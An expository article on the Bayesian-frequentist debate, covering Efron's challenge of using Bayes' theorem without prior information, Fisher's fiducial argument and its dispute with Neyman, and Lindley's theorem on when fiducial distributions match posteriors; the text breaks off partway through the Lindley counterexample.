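# Efron's challenge: can Bayesian belief and frequentist error control be unified?

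## What each school guarantees, and the problem Efron posed

Statistical inference means drawing conclusions about an unknown quantity from data partly shaped by chance. Two schools have long disagreed about how to do it. Bayesian statisticians express their knowledge of the quantity as a probability distribution and use Bayes' theorem to revise it when data arrive, so they need a distribution to start from. Frequentist statisticians use no starting distribution and judge a method by how often it would go wrong over many uses. "Efron's challenge" refers to the problem of using Bayes' theorem without prior information, which Bradley Efron, a statistician at Stanford University, posed in 1998 and again in 2013. A satisfactory answer would bring the schools much closer together and might unify them, although "unify" can mean several things here.

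### Bayes' theorem and coherence

Both schools begin with a statistical model, a family of probability distributions for the data, with one for each possible value of a parameter θ whose true value is fixed but unknown. Suppose an instrument's reading x follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution centred on the true value θ, with standard deviation 1. Once the reading is in, say x = 5, a statistician can hold it fixed and calculate how probable such a reading was under each value of θ. The resulting function of θ is the likelihood, in this case a bell curve with its peak at 5. It ranks values of θ by how well they account for the data, but it is not a probability distribution for θ, because the model gives probabilities only for x.

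To get from one to the other, Bayes' theorem needs a further ingredient, the prior: a probability distribution π(θ) for the parameter before the data. The theorem, which Richard Price published in 1763 after Thomas Bayes's death, then gives the posterior, the distribution after the data:

π(θ | x) = c · π(θ) · f(x | θ),

where f(x | θ) is the likelihood and c is whatever constant makes the total probability 1.

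Efron (2013), in *A 250-Year Argument*, recounts how a physicist expecting twin boys asked him how likely they were to be identical. Her doctor had told her that a third of twin births are identical, so the prior odds were 1 to 2. Identical twins are always the same sex and fraternal twins are half the time, so a same-sex sonogram is twice as probable for identical twins. Multiplying the prior odds of 1/2 by this likelihood ratio of 2 gives posterior odds of 1, an even chance. Equivalently, of 300 twin births, 100 are identical and same-sex, 100 are fraternal and same-sex, and 100 are mixed, so half of the same-sex pairs are identical.

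The Bayesian school promises that this answer is coherent. Degrees of belief are coherent when no combination of bets at the corresponding rates guarantees a loss for the person who holds them. Someone who would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the twins are identical, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if they are fraternal, loses 20 cents whatever happens. Following the rules of probability prevents such losses, and updating by Bayes' theorem extends the protection to bets that depend on the data. The statistician Ryan Martin writes in *No-prior Bayes reIMagined* (2026) that, given genuine prior information, posterior probabilities are the unique coherent updates of the prior beliefs. The guarantee covers the step from prior to posterior but not the prior itself.

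Without the doctor's figure, the physicist needs another prior for p, the share of twins who are identical. Pierre-Simon Laplace, who seems to have found the theorem independently in the 1770s, would have spread the probability evenly over all values of p from 0 to 1. The physicist's chance of having identical twins then rises from 1/2 to 2/3, the figure Efron gives in *Bayes' Theorem in the 21st Century* (2013), a short article for *Science*. (The longer article gives 61.4%, the average of 2p/(1 + p) over the flat prior, which leaves out the revision of p that the sonogram calls for.) But ignorance gives no reason to spread the probability evenly over p rather than over its square root. Using the square root lowers the average value of p from 1/2 to 1/3, and the physicist's chance drops back to 1/2.

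A reply, *Comment on "Bayes' Theorem in the 21st Century" by Bradley Efron* (2013), objects that the example only combines pieces of expert knowledge, without learning from data. The physicist's twins turned out to be fraternal. Starting from a flat prior for the chance that twin boys are identical, that single case leaves a 95% range of 0.01 to 0.84, which is too wide to be informative. This is a fair objection to treating 2/3 as a firm answer, but the difficulty about scales remains, because a prior flat in the square root of that chance would also move the ends of the range.

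### Coverage, and what it leaves out

A frequentist keeps the model, drops the prior, and studies a procedure, which is a rule that turns any data set into an estimate, a test or an interval. For the instrument above, one such rule is to report the interval from x − 1.645 to x + 1.645. Whatever θ is, the reading x falls within 1.645 of it in 90% of repetitions, and the interval contains θ in exactly those repetitions. The coverage of an interval rule is the proportion of repeated samples in which the interval contains the true value. A rule with at least 90% coverage at every value of θ yields 90% confidence intervals. Calibration is a broader term for how well the strength of stated conclusions matches how often they are right in repeated sampling.

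When x = 5, the interval runs from 3.355 to 6.645. The 90% is a property of the rule that produces the interval. This particular interval either contains θ or does not, and frequentist theory assigns no probability to either case. Efron (1998), in *R. A. Fisher in the 21st Century*, calls the claim that θ has a 90% probability of lying in the reported interval "the classic wrong interpretation of confidence".

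Neither guarantee implies the other. Suppose θ has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a reading x is normal around θ with standard deviation 1. The posterior is then normal around x/2, and its central 90% interval is x/2 ± 1.163. If θ varies from case to case as the prior describes, 90% of these intervals contain it. But the coverage is 98% when θ is fixed at 0 and 25% when it is fixed at 3. The low coverage at 3 does no harm if the prior is right, because values near 3 hardly ever occur. If the prior is wrong, a statistician's intervals can miss θ three times out of four even though the statistician's beliefs are coherent.

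Confidence intervals can fail in the opposite way. In *Modern Science and the Bayesian-Frequentist Controversy*, Efron recalls meeting particle physicists whose best unbiased estimate of the neutrino's mass was negative. Suppose θ in the instrument example is a mass, which cannot be negative, and the reading is −2. The 90% interval then runs from −3.645 to −0.355, so it contains only impossible values. The rule still has 90% coverage, but this interval clearly misses θ.

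According to Efron, a Bayesian aims to do very well against one prior, presumably the right one, while a frequentist aims to do well, or at least not badly, against every possible prior. Frequentist coverage fits this description, because a rule that covers θ 90% of the time at each value of θ also covers it 90% of the time on average over any prior. In *Valid and efficient imprecise-probabilistic inference with partial priors, I. First results* (2022), Martin argues that someone with no prior information cannot rule out any prior, and so in effect has to consider them all.

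In the *Science* article, Efron shows how these differences could affect drug approval. He imagines a research team that compares two drugs for seven years, tests the accumulating data as it goes, and stops the first time the result reaches the 0.05 significance level. A single test at that level would raise a false alarm in 5% of trials of equally good drugs. Repeated tests might push the rate to 15%, so a frequentist regulator rejects the submission. A Bayesian regulator ignores the earlier tests, because the posterior depends only on the prior and the final data. Efron considers this convenient but potentially dangerous when the prior has no firm basis in experience.

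The 1998 article sorts the disagreements into four kinds. Bayesians think of an individual making a decision, while frequentists think of persuading a scientific community. A drug company's own opinion of a new drug may matter to the company when it plans its research, but it doesn't matter to the US Food and Drug Administration. Bayesians also value coherence, whereas frequentists look for the best procedure for each problem and accept some inconsistency. For example, the best unbiased estimate of e^θ need not equal e raised to the best unbiased estimate of θ. Third, Bayesians combine information from every source, while frequentists tend to pick a small question that they can answer optimally. Finally, the two schools differ in temperament, in how optimistic or pessimistic they are about trusting a model.

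### The problem in Efron's words

Few statisticians would object to Bayesian methods if genuine priors were always available. But Efron observes that scientists like to work on new questions, where there is little past experience to draw on. He estimates that about a quarter of the papers in an applied statistics journal he edited used Bayes' theorem, and almost all of those started from "uninformative" priors, which authors choose in the hope that they will add no information.

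In 1998 Efron described what such authors need: "a universal recipe for applying Bayes theorem in the absence of prior information". He called the theory "objective Bayes" and thought that a widely accepted version would have immense theoretical and practical importance, especially for messy problems with evidence from many different sources. Bayesian methods combine such evidence well, and computers can now do the calculations, but someone still has to choose the prior. Efron said that any candidate theory would need good frequentist properties in familiar situations, such as reasonable coverage for whatever replaces confidence intervals. He thought that something like the fiducial argument, Ronald Fisher's attempt to get a posterior without a prior, might play a part.

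The better-known statement is from Efron's *Discussion* (2013), a comment in the *International Statistical Review* (pages 41 and 42) on Min-ge Xie and Kesar Singh's survey of confidence distributions, which give confidence intervals at every level at once. Efron described "the use of Bayes theorem in the absence of prior information" as perhaps "the most important unresolved problem in statistical inference". Martin quotes the sentence in 2026 without the "perhaps" and sets out to resolve the problem. His earlier review, *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025), keeps the hedge and calls it "Efron's problem".

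Efron's own practice, which he described in *Science* the same year, shows that he considered the matter far from settled. He uses Bayes' theorem when genuine prior information exists. He estimates the prior from the data when many parallel cases are available, a method called empirical Bayes. Otherwise, he treats uninformative priors with caution and checks the results by other methods, usually frequentist ones.

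### Twenty-two students

An example in *A 250-Year Argument* shows why the checking matters. Twenty-two students each took two tests, one in mechanics and one in vectors, and the correlation between the two scores was 0.498. The parameter is the true correlation, which a far larger group of students would show. Efron assumes that the pairs of scores follow a bivariate normal distribution, the two-dimensional version of the bell curve.

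Jerzy Neyman, who developed the theory of confidence intervals in the 1930s, gave a method for finding the limits. The lower limit, 0.164, is the value of θ at which a sample correlation above 0.498 would have a probability of 5%. The upper limit, 0.717, is the value at which a sample correlation below 0.498 would have a probability of 5%. Intervals built this way contain the true θ 90% of the time because the lower limit is too high only when the sample correlation lands in the top 5% of its distribution under the true θ, and the upper limit is too low only when it lands in the bottom 5%.

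For the Bayesian calculation, Efron uses a general formula from the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys that derives a prior from the model. For the correlation θ, this prior is proportional to 1/(1 − θ²). The posterior has 5% of its probability below 0.164 and 5% above 0.718, so the Bayesian and frequentist intervals differ by 0.001 at one end and agree to three decimals at the other.

Efron then considers a different parameter for the same 22 students. The eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, λ₁ and λ₂, are the variances along the long and short axes of the elliptical cloud of points. The interest parameter, the quantity one wants to know, is now the eigenvalue ratio θ = λ₁/(λ₁ + λ₂), which is the share of the total variance that lies along the long axis. It equals 1/2 for a round cloud and approaches 1 as the cloud narrows to a line. The bivariate normal model has five parameters, which leaves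 four nuisance parameters, unknowns that are not of interest themselves but that the analysis has to account for.

| Parameter | Estimate | Bayesian 90% limits, Jeffreys prior | Frequentist 90% limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.498 | 0.164 to 0.718 | 0.164 to 0.717 (Neyman) |
| Eigenvalue ratio | 0.793 | 0.68 to 0.89 | 0.63 to 0.88 (bootstrap) |

The approximate frequentist limits for the ratio come from the bootstrap, a simulation method that Efron invented. He generated 10,000 artificial classes of 22 students from the fitted model and computed the ratio for each. It exceeded the model's own value of 0.793 in 58% of them, so the estimate tends to run too high. In the extreme case, a sample from a perfectly round cloud always comes out somewhat elongated. The bootstrap corrects for this bias by moving the limits down. The Bayesian limits stay higher, especially at the lower end.

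Efron's explanation concerns the nuisance parameters. Shifting or rescaling the marks on either test leaves the correlation unchanged, so the distribution of the sample correlation depends only on the true correlation, θ, and the problem in effect has one unknown. As θ rises from −1 to 1, the probability of a sample correlation above 0.498 rises from 0 to 1, as the cumulative probability of a posterior does, and with Jeffreys' prior the two curves nearly coincide. Efron says the eigenvalue ratio problem cannot be reduced to one unknown in this way.

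Efron's statement goes too far when there are only two tests. Shifting, rotating or uniformly magnifying the cloud leaves its estimated ratio unchanged, so the distribution of the estimate depends only on the true ratio. With three or more tests, further eigenvalues enter and his statement holds. The more important difference is how he did the two Bayesian calculations. For the correlation, he first eliminated the nuisance parameters and then put a prior on the one remaining unknown. For the ratio, he put Jeffreys' prior on all five parameters together and integrated out four of them, that is, averaged over their possible values.

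The five-parameter prior is meant to be neutral about all five quantities jointly, but it favors elongated clouds. In terms of the eigenvalues, the part of the prior that involves the ratio θ is proportional to (2θ − 1)/(θ²(1 − θ)²), which is zero for a round cloud and rises without limit as θ approaches 1. This bias is in the same direction as the error in the estimate, and 22 students are too few to outweigh it. Efron reports that Jeffreys' prior fails to give accurate confidence limits in most problems with nuisance parameters. Other priors do better, but a prior that suits one interest parameter may not suit another.

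### What "unification" could mean

In the least demanding sense, the two schools are unified if they arrive at the same numbers. They do so almost perfectly in the correlation example, and for many practical purposes that may be enough. Efron remarks that if such agreement were usual, "peace would break out in the land of statistics". But the eigenvalue ratio shows that agreement on a particular parameter under a particular prior may be a coincidence specific to that case.

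A more demanding aim is a single procedure whose output is both coherent as a set of beliefs and calibrated at every value of the parameter. Efron's 1998 test moves toward this aim, although it requires only "reasonable" coverage in familiar cases. What coherence should mean here is disputed. Without prior beliefs there is nothing to update, and Martin argues that posterior probabilities must then be justified by their reliability, meaning that they are seldom high for false hypotheses or low for true ones. A defender of coherence can answer that betting rates that allow a sure loss are defective however reliable they are.

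In the most ambitious sense, unification would mean a single concept of probability, so that a degree of belief about the case at hand and a frequency over repeated cases would be the same thing, or one would follow from the other. The doctor's figure of one third comes close, because it is both a frequency among twin births and a sensible degree of belief for a couple who know nothing else about their twins. The correlation between two tests has no comparable population of correlations behind it, and a procedure could satisfy both schools' requirements there without settling what its probabilities mean. Efron does not insist on unification in this sense and describes the two philosophies as "more orthogonal than antithetical". In a 1990 remark quoted in *Towards Strong AI* (2024), the statistician John Tukey saw no chance of "a single unifying approach to inference".

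## Fisher's fiducial argument, step by step

Ronald Fisher learned at school to use Bayes' theorem with a flat prior, and for some years he saw no reason to question it. A dispute with Karl Pearson and several colleagues helped change his mind. According to Zabell (1992), in *R. A. Fisher and the Fiducial Argument*, they wrongly accused Fisher in 1917 of putting an unsuitable prior on a correlation. Fisher replied that their own prior turned a sample value of 0.600 into a reported 0.462, only 0.002 above the value they had assumed most probable before seeing any data.

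Fisher did not publish an alternative until *Inverse Probability* (1930). There he objected that a flat prior is as arbitrary as any other because it depends on the choice of scale, as the twins example in the previous section showed. He then described a way to reach probability statements about θ without a prior.

### One reading from a normal distribution

The argument is easiest to follow with the instrument from the previous section, whose reading is normally distributed around the true value θ with standard deviation 1. Let X be the reading as a random variable, before it is observed, and x the observed value.

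1. The error X − θ has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, whatever the value of θ. A function of data and parameter with this property, that its distribution is the same for every parameter value, is a pivot.
2. So X − θ is below 1.645 with probability 95%, again whatever the value of θ.
3. The inequality X − θ < 1.645 is the same as θ > X − 1.645. The random limit X − 1.645 therefore falls below θ with probability 95%.
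4. The instrument shows x = 5. Put 5 in place of X and conclude that θ is greater than 3.355 with probability 95%.

Nobody disputes the first three steps. Step 3 mentions θ, but only X is random. Step 4 turns this statement about a random X into one about a fixed θ. Once the observed value 5 replaces X, nothing random remains in the inequality θ > 3.355, so the 95% has to be a probability about θ itself, but the model gives θ no distribution.

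Repeating the four steps at all the other percentages gives a complete distribution for θ, called the fiducial distribution. Here it is a normal distribution centred on 5 with standard deviation 1. In effect, the argument gives 5 − θ the same distribution that X − θ had before the reading.

One argument for step 4 is that a reading of 5 gives no information about whether this particular error was above or below 1.645, at least to someone who knows nothing else about θ. If 95% was the right figure before the reading, such a person seems to have no reason to revise it. Fisher tried to turn this reasoning into a proof in much of what he wrote on the subject over the next three decades.

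Bayes' theorem gives the same result with a prior spread evenly over the whole line, but Fisher did not want to defend the result that way. In *The Fiducial Argument in Statistical Inference*, Fisher (1935) wrote that searching for priors that reproduce the fiducial numbers obscures a difference in meaning between fiducial and Bayesian statements.

### The general formula

Fisher's 1930 paper covers any problem with one parameter θ and a suitable statistic T, meaning a number that one can calculate from the data. Write F(t; θ) for the probability that T is at most t when the parameter is θ. In the cases Fisher had in mind, T tends to be larger when θ is larger, so for a fixed t, F falls as θ rises. After observing t, the fiducial probability that the parameter is at most θ is 1 − F(t; θ), and the fiducial density is the derivative of that:

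f(θ) = −∂F(t; θ)/∂θ.

For the instrument, F(x; θ) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most x − θ. Differentiating with respect to θ and changing the sign gives the bell curve centred on x, as before. The reasoning is also the same, because F(T; θ) is itself a pivot, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever θ is.

Zabell points out that Fisher never specified the conditions on F exactly. The formula needs T to be continuous, and F to be smooth in θ and to fall steadily as θ rises. F must also run from 1 down to 0 over the possible values of θ, or the probabilities will not add up to 1. This last condition can fail when θ is a mass, which cannot be negative. If the instrument reads −2, F is only 0.023 at θ = 0, so the probabilities of all the possible masses add up to only 0.023.

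Fisher gave a more playful application in a 1934 letter to Harold Jeffreys. A traveller lands by parachute at a random point in a circular city and finds that the centre is one kilometre away. If the city's radius is R kilometres, the probability of landing within one kilometre of the centre is 1/R², the ratio of the two areas. The fiducial probability that the radius exceeds R is therefore also 1/R², which gives a fiducial density of 2/R³ for R above 1. Fisher calculated a median radius of √2 kilometres, a mean radius of 2 kilometres and an infinite mean area. In this letter he treated the fiducial distribution for one observed distance as an ordinary probability distribution with a median and a mean, although his published account in 1930 was more guarded.

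### Four pairs and a correlation of 0.99

For his published example Fisher chose the correlation coefficient, the subject of the quarrel with Pearson. Suppose a scientist has only four pairs of observations. Let r be the correlation in the sample and ρ the correlation in the population. Fisher had derived the distribution of r in 1915, and F. E. Allan used it to calculate, for a range of values of ρ, the value that r exceeds in just 5% of samples. A few of the entries, rounded, are:

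| True correlation ρ | Value that r exceeds in 5% of samples |
|---|---|
| −0.762 | 0.145 |
| 0 | 0.900 |
| 0.462 | 0.969 |
| 0.762 | 0.990 |
| 0.905 | 0.996 |

Anyone who knows ρ can use the table to predict r, but Fisher used it to infer ρ from r. If the sample gives r = 0.99, the matching value of ρ is about 0.765, which he called the "fiducial 5 per cent" value. The true ρ can be below 0.765 only if r has landed above its own 95% point, which happens once in 20 trials. "In this sense", Fisher wrote, ρ has "a probability of just 1 in 20" of being less than 0.765.

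The same calculation with a larger sample gives the lower limit of 0.164 for the 22 students in the previous section. The curve described there, which gives the probability of a sample correlation above 0.498 for each true correlation, is Fisher's fiducial distribution function for that problem.

Fisher explained what he meant by "in this sense" by comparing his figure with a Bayesian one. For some prior, the posterior probability that ρ is below 0.765, given r = 0.99, could be 10% rather than 5%. In terms of frequencies, this would mean drawing populations at random according to the prior, taking four pairs from each, and keeping only the samples in which r is exactly 0.99. Of the populations that remain, 10% would have a ρ below 0.765. The fiducial 5% instead covers all samples of four, whatever their r. Each sample has its own limit, and the true ρ lies below that limit in 5% of them.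 Fisher saw no contradiction between the two percentages because they refer to different sets of samples.

On this account, the 5% describes the whole run of cases, as Neyman's confidence levels would a few years later, and not just the cases in which r is 0.99. A blog post on the exchange, *Can’t Take the Fiducial Out of Fisher* (2019), proposes reading the 1930 claim this way. On its reading, the probability belongs to the pivot, and a particular conclusion about the parameter is one member of a hypothetical series of statements, 95% of which will be true. Without step 4, which this reading leaves out, the argument is sound. Fisher's language fits this reading less neatly, because he also described his result as "a definite probability statement about the unknown parameter", and in the same paper he called probability a numerical measure of rational belief.

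### Student's t

In most real problems the standard deviation is unknown as well as the mean. William Gosset, who published under the name "Student", had dealt with this in 1908. For n observations from a normal population with mean μ, let x̄ be the sample mean and s the sample standard deviation, and define

t = (x̄ − μ)√n / s.

The distribution of t depends on n but not on μ or the population's standard deviation, so t is a pivot. The inequality t > t₁ is equivalent to μ < x̄ − t₁s/√n, so both have the same known probability. As t₁ runs over all real values, so does the upper limit for μ. This gives a complete fiducial distribution for μ, even though the population's standard deviation is unknown.

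Fisher's *Uncertain Inference* (1936) gives the figures for 15 observations. If the population's standard deviation were known, the standardised error of the mean would exceed 1.960 in one sample in 40. When the sample estimate s replaces the known value, this threshold rises to 2.145 to allow for the uncertainty in s. The fiducial probability that μ is less than x̄ − 2.145s/√15 is therefore one in 40.

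Charles Darwin compared the heights of cross-fertilised and self-fertilised plants in 15 pairs. The mean difference was 20.93 eighths of an inch, and its standard error, s/√15, was 9.746. Multiplying 9.746 by 2.145 gives 20.90, so the limits for the true difference are 0.03 and 41.83. Fisher would assign a probability of 1 in 40 to a true difference below 0.03. This version of the argument is older than the general one. Fisher credited it to the biologist E. J. Maskell, a colleague at the Rothamsted agricultural station who left in 1926.

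### Why Fisher restricted the argument

A confidence interval needs only a procedure with the right coverage. Fisher required more for a fiducial interval, and his reasons explain much of his later hostility to Neyman.

Fisher required continuous data because counts give only inequalities. A count moves in jumps, so "at most 2" and "fewer than 2" have different probabilities, and inverting them gives different distributions for the parameter. In *The Logic of Inductive Inference* (1935), he gives the example of a study of criminals' twin brothers. Among 13 identical twins, 10 had convictions, against 2 of 17 fraternal twins. A test at the 1% level rules out any hypothesis on which the odds of conviction for identical twins are less than 2.084 times the odds for fraternal twins. Fisher says the fiducial probability of a ratio below 2.084 would be exactly 1% if the data were continuous, but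 with these counts he could say only that it is no more than 1%. He solved the problem for experiments in which a biologist estimates the density of micro-organisms by diluting a fluid repeatedly until samples come out sterile. Choosing the first dilution partly at random makes the result continuous, so the fiducial statement is exact.

Fisher also insisted on using all the information in the data. Suppose the instrument gives two independent readings, 5 and then 3. Using only the first gives a 5% probability that θ is below 3.355. Using the mean of the two readings, which is 4 with a standard deviation of 0.707, gives 18%. Both figures come from a pivot, and limits calculated either way have their stated coverage. The figures are compatible as frequencies of two different procedures, but a person cannot hold both as degrees of belief about the same θ. In his own example, Fisher replaced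 s in Student's t with an estimate from the average absolute deviation, which also produces a pivot and a conflicting distribution for μ.

Fisher's remedy was to allow only sufficient statistics. A statistic is sufficient if, once its value is fixed, the distribution of the rest of the sample doesn't depend on the parameter. The mean of the two readings is sufficient for θ, but the first reading alone is not. Fisher thought this requirement marked a general difference between uncertain and deductive reasoning. A theorem proved from three of five axioms stays proved when the other two are considered, but an uncertain conclusion can change when more information is added. In an example from the logician John Venn, the death rate of the English is higher in Madeira than in England, while for tuberculous patients it is higher in England. An adviser who knows that a man has tuberculosis must therefore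 take it into account when advising him whether to move to Madeira.

Sufficient estimates exist only for special models. For other models, Fisher hoped to recover the information that the estimate loses by using ancillary statistics, which are features of the sample whose distribution does not depend on the parameter but which indicate how precise the estimate is. He did not know whether suitable ones always exist. At Harvard in 1936, he posed an equivalent problem to his audience, which was how to divide the farmland of an Egyptian village so that each household's share of the harvest stays the same however high the Nile rises.

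The last restriction, that there must be no prior knowledge of the parameter, came much later. Fisher (1958), in *The Nature of Probability*, defends it by the same principle. If someone knows the prior distribution of μ, Bayes' theorem will usually give a different answer, which must replace the fiducial answer because the fiducial argument leaves out part of the data. In 1930 he had held that the two answers could coexist. Zabell found a letter from 1954 in which Fisher criticised Neyman for ignoring a warning about prior knowledge in the 1930 paper, but the paper contains no such warning.

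### From frequencies to recognisable subsets

For some years Fisher kept to the frequency account. In 1935 he still described the fiducial distribution as "true of the aggregate of all samples without selection", and said that it did not apply to any special selection of x̄ and s. Problems began when he extended the argument to the difference between the means of two populations with unequal variances. In 1936 the English statistician Maurice Bartlett noticed that Fisher's solution did not have its stated error rate in repeated samples from the same populations.

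By 1939 Fisher had given up the frequency standard rather than the solution, arguing that a scientist's inferences from a unique pair of samples cannot depend on imaginary other samples. This left step 4 without support. In 1945 he offered an example with two observations from a continuous population. Each has an even chance of being above the population median, so both are above it with probability 1/4. Fisher then took two actual observations, "now regarded as fixed parameters", and said that the median is less than both with probability 1/4. But this only repeats step 4, and Zabell calls the passage "a complete admission of failure".

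In his 1956 book, *Statistical Methods and Scientific Inference*, Fisher finally admitted that the move from the pivot to the particular parameter "has been disputed" and deserved examination. He now had a general account of when a frequency applies to a single case, and he set it out again in a 1957 lecture, published as *The Nature of Probability*. In his account, a correct probability statement needs a reference set that has a known frequency and includes the case at hand. It must also be impossible to recognise a relevant subset, which is a smaller group that contains the case and has a different frequency.

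Fisher's examples in the lecture are births and dice. A registrar who finds that 51% of births are boys can give 51% as the probability for the next one. But if the next birth is a first birth, and first births have a higher proportion of boys, the registrar must use the figure for first births. A gambler betting on an ace can recognise throws made on a Friday, but they produce aces as often as any other throws. Throws that come up odd have a different frequency of aces, but the gambler cannot pick them out in advance. If a clairvoyant friend nudged the gambler before certain throws, and a third of those throws were aces, the gambler's probability of an ace after a nudge would be a third rather than a sixth.

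For Student's t, the reference set consists of all samples of a given size from all normal populations, each with its own μ, x̄ and s. In this set, μ lies below the 5% fiducial limit 5% of the time. Fisher argued that nobody can recognise a subset with a different frequency. Prior knowledge of μ could identify one, but he assumed there was no such knowledge. Some further feature of the sample might also identify one if x̄ and s left information unused, but they are sufficient statistics. On this account, the 5% probability applies to the actual sample just as a probability of one sixth applies to the gambler's next throw.

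The argument has a gap because sufficiency does not rule out using x̄ and s themselves, which the scientist knows, to pick out a subset. It shows only that other features of the sample add nothing once x̄ and s are given. Fisher relied on intuition here. When the statistician George Barnard questioned him about it in 1955, he replied that the matter could "scarcely be disputed". In 1963, a year after Fisher's death, Buehler and Feddersen proved that recognisable subsets do exist for Student's t.

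Fisher barely announced his change of position. In 1956 he wrote that he had been wrong to see "a difference in logical content" between fiducial and Bayesian probabilities, but he gave the impression that he had corrected the mistake long before. Zabell shows that Fisher still wrote in the 1953 edition of his textbook *The Design of Experiments* that the two kinds of statement have a different logical content. The 1960 edition has "basis" instead of "content". In private Fisher was less sure of himself, and he once told the Bayesian statistician Leonard Savage, "I don't understand yet what fiducial probability does."

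### Neyman's reading of the same intervals

Jerzy Neyman arrived in London in 1934 and that June presented his confidence intervals to the Royal Statistical Society as a development of Fisher's theory. The fiducial and confidence methods can give identical limits for a single normal mean or a correlation, and many statisticians in the 1930s thought they were the same theory.

Neyman interpreted the percentage differently. His *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation* (1937) separates random variables from unknown constants. He did not know the 1000th decimal of π, but it is not random, so the probability that it is a 7 is either 0 or 1. Likewise, once a pair of limits has been calculated from data, the probability that the parameter lies between them is either 0 or 1. Neyman therefore applied the percentage to the rule that produces the limits.

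He justified this by arguing that if a statistician always follows rules with, say, 99% coverage, about 99% of the resulting statements will be correct in the long run, even if each concerns a different experiment and a different parameter. In the instrument example, Neyman accepts steps 1 to 3 but rejects step 4. The statistician may state that θ is greater than 3.355 and add that 95% of statements made this way are true.

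Fisher's first response was friendly. He called Neyman's generalisation "a wide and very handsome one", but said that it had considerable drawbacks. It allowed statements based on inefficient estimates, it replaced exact probabilities with inequalities when the data were counts, and with several parameters nobody had shown that its statements fitted together into a single distribution. The break came in March 1935, after Neyman presented a paper on agricultural experiments that criticised some of Fisher's most important work. Fisher opened the discussion by saying that he had hoped for a subject on which Neyman could speak with authority. Zabell thinks that the reasons for so sharp an attack are a matter for conjecture. The two men worked in the same building at University College London, and the common room their groups shared became notorious for its atmosphere, but in print Fisher mostly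 ignored Neyman for the next twenty years.

This ended when Fisher (1955), in *Statistical Methods and Scientific Induction*, attacked the idea that significance tests are acceptance procedures that lead to "decisions". He also accused Neyman of breaking the rules of deductive logic. Neyman accepted that x̄ − ts < μ < x̄ + ts has a probability of 95%, but when the data gave 92.99 < μ < 93.01, he denied that the probability still applied. To Fisher, this was like accepting a general truth and rejecting an instance of it.

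In *Note on an Article by Sir Ronald Fisher* (1956), Neyman answered with examples that the statistician David Blackwell had suggested he look for. If X is normal with mean zero, the probability that X < 0 is 1/2. If X turns out to be 1.72, substituting that value gives the absurd result that 1.72 < 0 with probability 1/2. Similarly, the probability of exactly one head in two tosses of a fair coin is 1/2. If both tosses land heads, substituting 2 for the number of heads gives a probability of 1/2 that 2 = 1.

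These examples defeat the charge of bad logic, because they show that substituting an observed value into a true probability statement can produce a false one. They are less effective against the position Fisher reached in the same year. In both, the observation settles the question, because 1.72 belongs to the recognisable subset of positive values, in which X < 0 never happens. An instrument reading of 5, however, does not settle whether θ is greater than 3.355. Fisher could agree that substitution usually fails and maintain that it succeeds when no relevant subset is recognisable. He would then have to prove that there is no such subset and explain why its absence turns a frequency into a probability for the single case. His ally Frank Yates had conceded in 1939 that the fiducial argument introduced a new principle, one that could not be deduced from accepted methods by the rules of logic.

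Fisher thought Neyman's version no longer gave an inference from the data. A scientist with one sample wants to know what that sample shows about μ, and Neyman offered a success rate over many estimates. Neyman thought the 95% was true only as a statement about a random quantity, which Fisher's version lacked. He traced the many "paradoxes" of fiducial theory to that one oversight.

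## Where fiducial probability breaks the rules of probability

Neyman rejected the last step of Fisher's argument, but accepting it also leads to problems. From 1956, Fisher held that fiducial probability is ordinary probability, with the same meaning as a posterior probability. If so, we should be able to use Bayes' theorem to update a fiducial distribution when new data arrive, and two valid ways of deriving the same quantity should give the same answer, but in general they don't.

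### Lindley's theorem

In *Fiducial Distributions and Bayes' Theorem* (1958), the Bayesian statistician Dennis Lindley showed when Fisher's formula, applied to a problem with one parameter, gives a distribution that some prior could also have produced. This happens only when one can transform the data to a scale u and the parameter to a scale τ so that changing τ shifts the distribution of u without altering its shape. τ is then called a location parameter for u, and the prior has to be flat in τ. Grundy (1956), in *Fiducial distributions and prior distributions*, had already found one fiducial distribution that no prior could produce, and Lindley's theorem showed how common such cases are.

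The proof is short, and Taraldsen and Lindqvist (2015), in *Fiducial and Posterior Sampling*, reproduce its main steps. As before, F(t; θ) is the probability that the statistic T is at most t. Fisher's fiducial density is −∂F/∂θ. The density of the data is ∂F/∂t, so a prior h(θ) gives the posterior h(θ) · (∂F/∂t) / g(t), where g(t) makes the total probability 1. Setting the two equal and dividing by h(θ) gives

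−(1/h(θ)) · ∂F/∂θ = (1/g(t)) · ∂F/∂t.

Let H and G be functions whose derivatives are h and g, and measure the parameter by H(θ) and the data by G(t). On these scales, by the equation, F falls with the parameter exactly as fast as it rises with the data. F therefore depends only on the difference G(t) − H(θ), so changing θ only shifts the distribution of G(T). The prior on this scale is flat over the whole real line, which makes it improper, meaning that its total is infinite instead of 1. No proper prior for θ, however vague, reproduces a fiducial distribution exactly.

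A waiting time x with an exponential distribution and mean θ passes the test. Its distribution function is F(x; θ) = 1 − e^(−x/θ), so Fisher's formula gives the fiducial density (x/θ²)e^(−x/θ). The likelihood is (1/θ)e^(−x/θ). Multiplying it by the prior 1/θ, and then by x so that it integrates to 1, gives the same density. The two match because log x equals log θ plus the logarithm of a standard exponential variable, which makes log θ a location parameter for log x, and the prior 1/θ is flat in log θ.

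A second waiting time y causes no inconsistency. Updating the first fiducial distribution multiplies it by (1/θ)e^(−y/θ), which gives a density proportional to θ⁻³e^(−(x+y)/θ). Applying Fisher's formula directly to the total x + y, which is sufficient for θ, gives the same density.

### Two observations, three answers

For his counterexample Lindley devised a distribution that now carries his name and that engineers and biologists use to model lifetimes. *On Lindley-Exponential Distribution* (2014) gives its density, for positive x and θ, as

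f(x; θ) = θ²(1 + x)e^(−θx) / (1 + θ).

It is a mixture in which x is a single exponential waiting time with probability θ/(1 + θ) and the sum of two such times otherwise. The single wait becomes more likely as θ grows, so θ changes the shape of the distribution as well as its scale.

Larger values of θ go with smaller values of x here, so the sign in Fisher's formula reverses. The fiducial density works out as

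θx e^(−θx) · (1 + x + 1/(1 + θ)) / (1 + θ).

Dividing the fiducial density by the likelihood gives the prior a Bayesian would have needed, which is (1 + x + 1/(1 + θ))/θ up to a constant factor. This prior depends on x, so the Bayesian would have had to see the observation before choosing it.

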